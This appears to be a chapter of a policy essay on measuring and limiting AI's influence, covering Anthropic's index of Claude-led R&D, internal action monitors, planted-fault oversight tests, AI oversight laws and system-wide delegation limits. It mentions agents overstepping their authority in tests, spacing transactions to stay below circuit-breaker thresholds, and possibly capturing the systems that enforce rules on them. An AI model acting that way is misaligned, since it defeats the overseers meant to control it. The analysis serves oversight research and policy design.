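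AI's part in drafting and enforcing laws is harder to observe, since a published statute doesn't show who wrote the first draft. A parliament could require its staff to disclose AI drafting, but it would learn only how much text AI wrote, not whether legislators had chosen the policy and used AI just for the wording. A tax authority could publish how many penalties its software issues without an official's involvement and how often appeals against them succeed. A low success rate might mean that the software is accurate, or that the reviewers can't tell when it is wrong.

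Kulveit and colleagues also recommend tracking how a change in one system affects the others. For example, a fall in the share of public revenue that comes from taxing wages is an economic change, but it could be a warning sign that the state is coming to depend less on its citizens.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up with the technology. Many of these indicators would need new reporting duties before anyone could set limits on them.

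### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a statistic much closer to what an influence indicator would need. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and shares from which this table follows:

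| Level | What AI does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no person involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than that, or nothing | Less than 10% |

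The share at AL4 was below 1% in February 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes the rise slightly steeper.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method most fully. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much they used AI, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of AI involvement.

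Claude rated its own share of Anthropic's AI R&D work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, so one is a weak check on the other.

The steep rise may not continue. More than 64% of the work is at AL3, and a task moves up to AL4 once a person can stop directing it closely and only supervise. If many tasks are near that boundary, one modest improvement in the model could move a lot of them at once, and the share could then stall until the next improvement. Six months of data can't show whether the index will rise steadily or in jumps.

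AI also changes what work a company does. For this reason, a reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measuring the fraction of work that AI performs. For example, if researchers who run 100 experiments by hand added 300 cheap ones led by AI, AI's share would rise from zero to 75%, although the researchers would still run the same 100 experiments. In a post on the same blog, the author expects that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

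### What the index leaves out about control

By definition, a person supervises all the work at AL4, but the index doesn't measure how well. A supervisor who understands the experiment and would notice a flaw counts the same as one who approves the work without reading it. The index also doesn't show who chose the research question.

Anthropic published figures on oversight alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens each action before the agent takes it. That month it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system examines the transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 of them, or one or two in every 1,000, and sends the 50 most urgent to people. Through this channel, people look at roughly one transcript in every one or two million.

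That is very little human attention per transcript, but it doesn't prove that people have lost control, because researchers also see the work their own agents return to them. The block rate is also ambiguous, since agents may rarely try anything dangerous or the monitor may miss most of their dangerous attempts.

Outside researchers examined Anthropic between August and October, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty.

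METR's estimate is partly a check on what people inside the company believe. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

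An assessment like this is hard for anyone else to verify. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. A regulator that relied on a company's own published figures could have the same problem.

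One threshold is already in dispute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably reached the "dramatic acceleration" of AI research that its safety policy refers to. McCandlish says AI is speeding up the research but that it is hard to say by how much. If a law applied once the pace of progress had doubled, an estimated speedup of 1.3 to 3 times would let the company and the regulator each claim to be right.

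### Whether more AI means less influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post, objects that many proposed indicators don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everybody used AI to write all their code, they might lose nothing important, and many would be glad of the help. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the system or revise the arrangement.

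This objection applies to nearly every indicator above, including the index of AI-led research. The post proposes adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. For example, two permit offices might both let AI do 80% of the work, but caseworkers in the first can describe three recent cases in which they overruled the agent and explain why, while nobody in the second remembers doing so or knows the procedure for it. A researcher could learn from the interviews that the second office is the one to worry about, even though the adoption figures are the same.

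People can be wrong about their own influence, so interviewers should do more than ask how empowered they feel. The post suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. Someone holding a remote control for the universe has enormous formal power but can't use it if the buttons are unlabelled. A commenter compares a piano with a computer program that can produce any sound wave. The program can make far more sounds, but most people could compose much more easily at the piano. In the permit office, researchers could give the caseworkers 50 files and ask them to predict the agent's decision on each.

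Interviews and field studies are too slow for a country to run in every office each month, but it could use them to check whether an indicator that is easier to collect, such as the rate of AI adoption, still tracks human influence. If the studies find every year that the offices with high AI use are the ones where staff can't overrule the agent, the government has some reason to rely on the adoption rate between studies. If that pattern stops holding, the rate is no longer informative and needs replacing.

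### Changing the instruction and watching the result

A more direct way to measure influence is to change what people ask for and see whether the outcome changes. The head of the permit office could tell the agent to put wheelchair ramps first in randomly chosen weeks and give no instruction in the others. If 90% of ramp applications get a decision within a week when she gives the instruction and 40% when she doesn't, her instruction makes a difference of 50 percentage points. If the same test two years later shows a difference of 5 points, she has lost most of her control over the queue, whatever her formal powers are.

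Because chance decides when she gives the instruction, the test isolates its effect from everything else that varies between weeks, but it can't show where her instructions normally come from. An agent that always obeys her but has talked her into every policy she holds would get a perfect score. An agent she couldn't do without would also get one, unless somebody repeated the test with the agent switched off.

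Researchers can approximate assigning election results at random by comparing towns where a candidate narrowly won with towns where a similar candidate narrowly lost. Suppose towns that narrowly elect a council promising more housing issue 20% more building permits than towns that narrowly reject one. If the difference shrank to 2% in towns with AI planning systems and stayed at 20% elsewhere, votes would appear to matter less where AI does the planning. This measure is close to one of Kulveit and colleagues' political indicators, how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

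Such a result would come late, because it requires several elections and then years of permits. It could also be misleading, because the difference would shrink if rival candidates came to agree about housing. A government that follows votes closely may still serve people badly if AI shapes the culture in which they form their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues raise this concern about direct democracy, which would give citizens more power over the state but leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural change.

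Oversight is quicker to test. The post on measuring disempowerment suggests sending human overseers examples they should flag and counting how many they miss, which would reveal people who approve AI decisions without checking them. Hiding twenty faulty files among a month's applications would be enough to detect a large decline. If the caseworkers caught 19 in the first year and 6 in the third, the difference would be far too large to be chance.

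One commenter on the post warns that this would mostly find failures that are easy to anticipate and write down. Institutions can also fail after someone spots an error, because staff fear liability if they act or because the response is too slow. A better test would therefore keep following each planted file after a caseworker notices the error, until the office corrects the decision.

### When sign-offs become the target

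According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People change their behaviour to improve the number, so it no longer reflects what it was meant to measure.

The number of decisions that humans sign would probably become a worse measure of their influence if it were made a target. For example, a city might find that caseworkers sign 600 of the permit office's 1,000 monthly decisions and, to protect human influence, require them to sign 950. The office gets no extra money. Its head finds that caseworkers can meet the target in less time than before if an AI agent prepares a summary of each case with a sign-off button beneath it, so she moves most of them to other work.

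| Each month | Before the target | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a person signs | 600 | 950 |
| Time spent on each | 20 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Total time spent on review | 200 hours | 40 hours |
| Decisions that staff change | 60 | 5 |
| Planted faults that staff catch | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The official indicator has risen from 60% to 95%, even though the caseworkers have lost nearly all their effect on the permits. This can happen without anyone lying. Staff may be changing fewer decisions because the agent has improved and needs fewer corrections, but that wouldn't explain why they now miss 18 of the 20 planted faults.

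The pressure behind this example already exists in software. The Next Web reports that as Claude generates more code at Anthropic, human review has become the bottleneck. Reviewing faster is an obvious way to relieve it, although The Next Web doesn't suggest that Anthropic's reviewers have become careless.

Companies might respond to a limit on AI-led work with similar adjustments. If the legal maximum were 25%, a company with 26% of its research at AL4 could have someone type an extra instruction halfway through a few tasks and report those tasks as AL3. A company that wanted to impress investors might instead report AL3 tasks as AL4.

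A city could reward its offices for catching planted errors rather than for collecting signatures. Catching errors is harder to fake, but staff would learn what the planted files look like and might check for little else. An outside inspector could write new files every quarter and keep the dates secret. But the inspector would have to know the zoning rules well enough to write a convincing error, and fewer people will have that knowledge once agents do the checks everywhere.

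## Limits set on whole systems

Once a government has an indicator it trusts, it can set a limit on that indicator. A system-level constraint limits the total effect of many AI agents in a sector or society, and it is set outside any one agent's objective. The limit can apply without proof that a particular handover to AI does harm, even when the head of a permit office wants the handover and her applicants like the result.

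### From an indicator to a refusal

Suppose a country has 1,000 permit offices. Every quarter, inspectors visit a random sample of them, hide 20 faulty files among each office's applications and count how many the caseworkers catch. If the average falls below 14, the threshold parliament has set, no permit office may hand over another type of task to AI agents until the average recovers. If an office head then asks her agent to take over the zoning checks, it refuses. If she finds an agent that accepts, she and its supplier each pay a fine.

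The threshold needs a margin, because a freeze on new handovers doesn't restore skills that caseworkers have stopped practising. If the average would keep falling by two files a year for two years after the freeze, a parliament that wants it to stay at 10 or above has to impose the freeze at 14. Similarly, the outside cap on an advisor's influence in Oberman's model can't recover value that the advisor has already steered away.

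### The comparison with banks

Bank regulators already limit a total risk that no single firm's safety check captures. Suppose ten banks each hold $10 billion of the same bonds, and buyers can absorb $15 billion a week. Each bank can show that, on its own, it could sell its bonds within a week at a small loss. But if all ten try to sell in a crisis, their $100 billion of bonds overwhelms the buyers and the price collapses.

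Permit offices could make the same mistake about their fallback capacity. Suppose 1,000 offices use the same agent, each plans to hire ten retired caseworkers if it fails, and an inspector finds each office's plan sensible. If only 500 retired caseworkers in the country are willing to return, they can staff 50 offices, and a fault in the agent would leave the other 950 without staff.

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on the Basel III international standards, which include an extra capital requirement, the countercyclical capital buffer, for periods of rapid lending. A national regulator compares total lending in the country with GDP. As a guide, the buffer starts when that ratio is 2 percentage points above its long-run trend, and it reaches 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the ratio is 10 points above. Banks, including those whose own lending hasn't grown, then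 have to hold more of their shareholders' money against losses.

A limit on delegation could work similarly by requiring every office to keep more work in human hands as total delegation across the country rises. But regulators could draw on decades of records of credit booms and crashes when they set lending thresholds, and no such records exist for delegation to AI. Human judgement is also harder to measure than capital. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of losses at any bank, but a caseworker may think for an hour before signing a decision or not think at all. Stricter rules for banks have pushed some lending to firms that aren't banks, and an office under a limit could likewise pay a consultancy to prepare its decisions using AI.

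### Forms a limit can take

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in particular domains, and restricting its ownership of assets or participation in markets. Governments could also require people to do a fixed share of the work, or approve new delegation in stages. (Taxes, tradable permits and shared impact budgets would put a price on delegation instead.)

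| Form | Example in the permit office | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions in named areas | A person decides every demolition | Sign whatever the agent recommends |
| Required share of human-run work | Caseworkers handle 15% of files | Give them the simplest files |
| Cap on AI autonomy | The agent can't issue a permit itself | Approve its permits in bulk |
| Cap on AI asset ownership | The agent can't hold money | Let it manage an account in the city's name |
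| Staged approval | The agent may take 10% of files, then 25% after a test | Make the test easy |

Reserving named decisions for people protects the ones that matter most, such as whether to demolish a home. But if an office decides only three demolitions a month, its caseworkers get very little practice, and after some years they may no longer be able to judge one well. Requiring them to handle a share of all the work keeps them in practice, if someone outside the office picks the files at random. This rule gives no special protection to demolitions, so a city might want both rules.

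A ban on AI ownership addresses a more distant danger. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves, and a ban would stop such a system from building up its own wealth. It would have much less effect on a company whose human shareholders own everything while an AI makes every investment decision.

Unlike the others, staged approval requires whoever wants the handover to show that it is safe. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents may have to pass tests in a sealed environment before entering higher-risk sectors, but may not have to for low-risk ones. Testing the agent alone wouldn't show its effect on the office, so before each new stage the city could also have the caseworkers run the office for a week without the agent, and refuse the next stage if they couldn't keep up with the work at the required standard.

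### What a 15% share would cost

Suppose a case costs $100 when a caseworker handles it and $10 when the agent does. If the city requires caseworkers to handle 15% of the office's 1,000 monthly cases, the office pays 150 × $100 + 850 × $10 = $23,500. Without the rule it would pay $10,000. The difference of $13,500 a month is the office's incentive to evade the rule, and some ways of evading it are probably legal:

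| How the office handles 1,000 cases | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers do 150 typical cases | $23,500 |
| Caseworkers do the 150 easiest, at $40 each | $14,500 |
| The agent does all 1,000, and caseworkers spend $5 of their time signing each of 150 | $10,750 |
| The agent does all 1,000 | $10,000 |

The office avoids 94% of the cost of the rule by having caseworkers sign the agent's work, and its records still show full compliance. If it instead skipped the signatures and falsified the records, with a one in ten chance each month of inspectors catching it, the fine would have to exceed $135,000 to make honesty cheaper.

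The rule looks more affordable per application, at $13.50. That may be a reasonable price for keeping people in practice, but the rule more than doubles the budget of an office that could otherwise run on $10,000. The relative increase grows as AI gets cheaper. If the agent's cost fell to $1 a case, the extra cost would rise only slightly, to $14,850, but the office would spend nearly 16 times as much as it would without the rule.

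A 15% share also preserves less fallback capacity than it seems to. If each caseworker handles 50 cases a month, 150 cases keep three caseworkers busy, but processing 600 applications a month after a shutdown would take twelve. The city could spread the 150 cases among twelve people who spend most of their time on other work. Each would get 12 or 13 cases a month, which might or might not be enough to keep them competent.

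### Laws that require a human decision

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the EU or a member state can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

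The EU postponed these duties in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. A provider can also decide that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, even in a listed area. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, simplifies registration for such systems, but providers must still document their reasoning.

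California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on one, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate. For example, an employer couldn't use software's finding that an employee was chronically absent if her file showed that she was on protected leave. The statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might claim that the software was only one factor among several.

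Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the version he signed lets unions and employers waive it in a collective agreement and allows automated decisions in some defence and aircraft work. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

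The civil penalty is $500 per violation. In the permit office, where each falsely recorded case saves $90, a fine that size would deter cheating only if inspectors caught more than 18% of false cases.

SB 947 also restricts how an employer fires people but doesn't stop it from replacing them. The head of the permit office couldn't fire a caseworker only because the agent rated her badly, but could lay her off because the agent does her job. A separate law, SB 951, requires some employers to announce such layoffs. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the notice must list the affected jobs and the functions the employer is automating, and the state will publish summaries. These summaries could provide data for an influence indicator, but they will miss small workplaces. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New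 AI in Employment Bills* gives the threshold for a mass layoff as 50 employees within 30 days, more than twice the number of caseworkers in the permit office.

None of these duties had taken effect by November 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| SB 951, notices of layoffs that automation causes | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947, human review of firing and discipline | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, oversight in listed areas such as employment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
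| EU AI Act, oversight of AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Two other new California laws come closer to reserving whole areas for people. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other bars lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

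The European and Californian rules on human decisions all apply to one system or one decision at a time, and none limits how much work AI does in total. A country could comply with all of them while AI did nearly all the work in hospitals, law firms and personnel departments, as long as a person reviewed each case.

### Whether the required oversight is real

The main duties haven't taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how often reviewers under them change a decision. The evidence so far comes from the wording of the laws and from research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

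Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of this bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. Their conclusion comes from legal analysis rather than an experiment, but it fits the permit office. A caseworker who has two minutes per file and whose manager counts the files she signs has a strong reason to agree with the agent, however clearly its provider warns her about the bias.

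Article 14 also sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Someone who works 160 hours a month could spend almost ten minutes on each of 1,000 decisions, but less than a minute on each of 10,000. She would have the same legal power to override the system in both cases. A specialist interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

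California's rule may hold up better because SB 947 bars an employer that primarily relies on a system's output from using it until somebody has corroborated it. Under Article 14, the output stands unless somebody overrides it. An inattentive reviewer in California can still sign a form, but the employer may later have to show a court what evidence the reviewer looked at. However, a reviewer who uses the same data as the software could repeat a mistake in that data.

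### Safety rules for populations of agents

AI safety researchers have also begun to design limits for large groups of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents. For instance, a group of agents could write a financial analysis that none of them could write alone. One could find a company's filings, another could extract the figures, a third could calculate the trends, and a fourth could coordinate the others and write the summary. Someone who tested each agent separately would miss what the group could do.

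One proposal is for agents to trade with one another inside a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would have circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If transactions between agents suddenly multiplied or one group took most of the computing power, the circuit breakers would first slow down those agents and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity until someone had analysed the problem.

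Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would also have an unforgeable identity tied to a legally identified owner. A regulator could then add up everything that AI does in the permit office, even if the head splits the work among 40 suppliers or her agent advises her to buy another company's system.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Safety checks take time and computing power, so they worry that safer agents will lose customers to cheaper ones. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but acknowledge that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task reliably in advance.

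They also expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold, for example by spacing out transactions to avoid tripping a circuit breaker. They propose keeping the triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. A limit on delegation can't be entirely secret, because the head of an office has to know how much she may hand over. The city could publish the limit and keep only the timing and content of its inspections secret.

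The proposal mainly guards against a sudden rise in what agents can do together, so forty handovers in 40 months would trip none of its circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues describe a mature economy of agents as one where people mostly orchestrate and verify, which is already a great deal of delegation. They also consider a case in which agents set all the objectives and hire people only for narrow tasks. Such a sector could satisfy a 15% rule if people did 15% of the work but made none of the decisions, so a required human share would have to include decisions about aims. Much of the framework is still undeveloped, and the paper reports no tests of it.

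### Objections from the people who propose limits

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Limits reduce the value AI can produce, and the larger the reduction, the more people gain by evading them. In the permit office, increasing the required human share from 15% to 50% would raise the reward for evasion from $13,500 to $45,000 a month. A strict limit therefore needs much better enforcement than a mild one.

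Countries that adopt limits may also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues warn of a world in which the most powerful economies belong to the states whose people are most disempowered. How quickly countries with limits could fall behind depends on how much the limits slow growth. If limits reduced a country's growth by half a percentage point a year, a rival that started at the same size would be about 10% larger after 20 years. If they reduced it by two percentage points, the rival would be nearly 50% larger.

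This objection is weaker for some sectors than for others. A family that wants to build a house can't apply to a foreign permit office, so a city that keeps caseworkers spends more but doesn't lose applicants. Bank regulation suggests a partial remedy for sectors where foreign firms do compete. When one country raises its countercyclical buffer, regulators elsewhere apply the same rate to their own banks' loans in that country. A government could likewise apply its limit on delegation to every firm that sells in its country, wherever the firm is based. That would protect domestic firms in their home market but not when they export.

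The most serious objection is that limits can shift the burden of protecting people onto a state that may itself gradually stop serving them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that taxes AI profits and distributes the money. People who used to fund the state would then live on its payments, so they would lose economic influence over it while becoming more subject to its power. They make a similar point about culture, where a government that protects people from harmful AI content also gains power over what they read and watch.

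States also have their own reasons to delegate. AI can make a government cheaper to run and stronger against its rivals. A ruler may also prefer it to human officials, who can refuse an order for reasons of conscience. The regulator that inspects 1,000 permit offices might therefore start using AI for its inspections, and parliament might use AI to review the regulator. Tomašev and colleagues see a related danger in their own proposal, because powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central system that enforces the rules.

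A required share of human work is less exposed to this objection than redistribution is. It keeps people employed in the institutions they might need to resist, so the state still depends on them to some extent. Three caseworkers in each office would not give people much leverage, but the requirement could also cover the institutions that enforce the limit. If people had to carry out a fixed share of the regulator's inspections and make all court decisions about those inspections, a government that wanted to stop enforcing the limit would need their cooperation or would have to change the law in public.

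### What an agent's penalty could still do

An impact penalty works better once somebody else has set the limit. Suppose the law lets AI decide at most 850 of the office's 1,000 monthly files, and let n be the number it has decided so far. The agent's penalty could be

λ · max(n − 850, 0)

If each file is worth 1 point to the agent, any λ above 1 makes it stop at 850. The penalty is zero below the limit, so even a λ of 1,000 wouldn't discourage useful work, and the designer doesn't have to search for a narrow range of safe values. The designer also doesn't need to predict how the office would have run without the agent or decide whose influence matters, since the legislature settled that when it chose the limit.

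The limit also changes which requests the head can authorize. She could otherwise order the agent to take every file, and the agent would be within its instructions if it obeyed. Under the limit, she has no authority to hand over the 851st file, so an agent that refuses it is following the law rather than replacing her judgement with its own.

If 40 suppliers share the work, no agent can tell from its own records when the office reaches 850. A public register could count the files and show each agent whether the office has reached that number. Each agent should lose reward only for files that it decides itself after that point. If it also lost reward for other agents' files, it would have a reason to obstruct them.

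An agent could also make human review more genuine. For the 150 files that belong to caseworkers, it could withhold its recommendation until a caseworker has recorded her own decision, so that she couldn't meet the review requirement by simply copying the recommendation. It could also report how long reviews take and how often caseworkers disagree with it. The city would have to restrict these reports to totals for the whole office, or they would become another way to monitor individual workers.

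The head has little reason to buy an agent that reports on her office or refuses her orders. Competing suppliers would drop those features unless all of them had to include them, so the regulator would have to certify agents before offices could use them. Even certified agents will sometimes overstep their authority, as agents did in the SABench tests. The register should therefore also block any permit that exceeds the limit, whatever the agent does. The penalty would then mainly discourage the agent from looking for a way around the block.

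Strict enforcement could do harm in an emergency. If a flood tripled the number of applications to 3,000, three caseworkers could still handle only 150, and a 15% rule would leave 2,000 households waiting for permission to rebuild. Somebody would need the power to suspend the limit. Giving the agent that power would let it control the rule that restrains it, while the head could avoid the limit by declaring an emergency every month. The city council could instead grant a suspension that expires after 60 days unless councillors vote to renew it.
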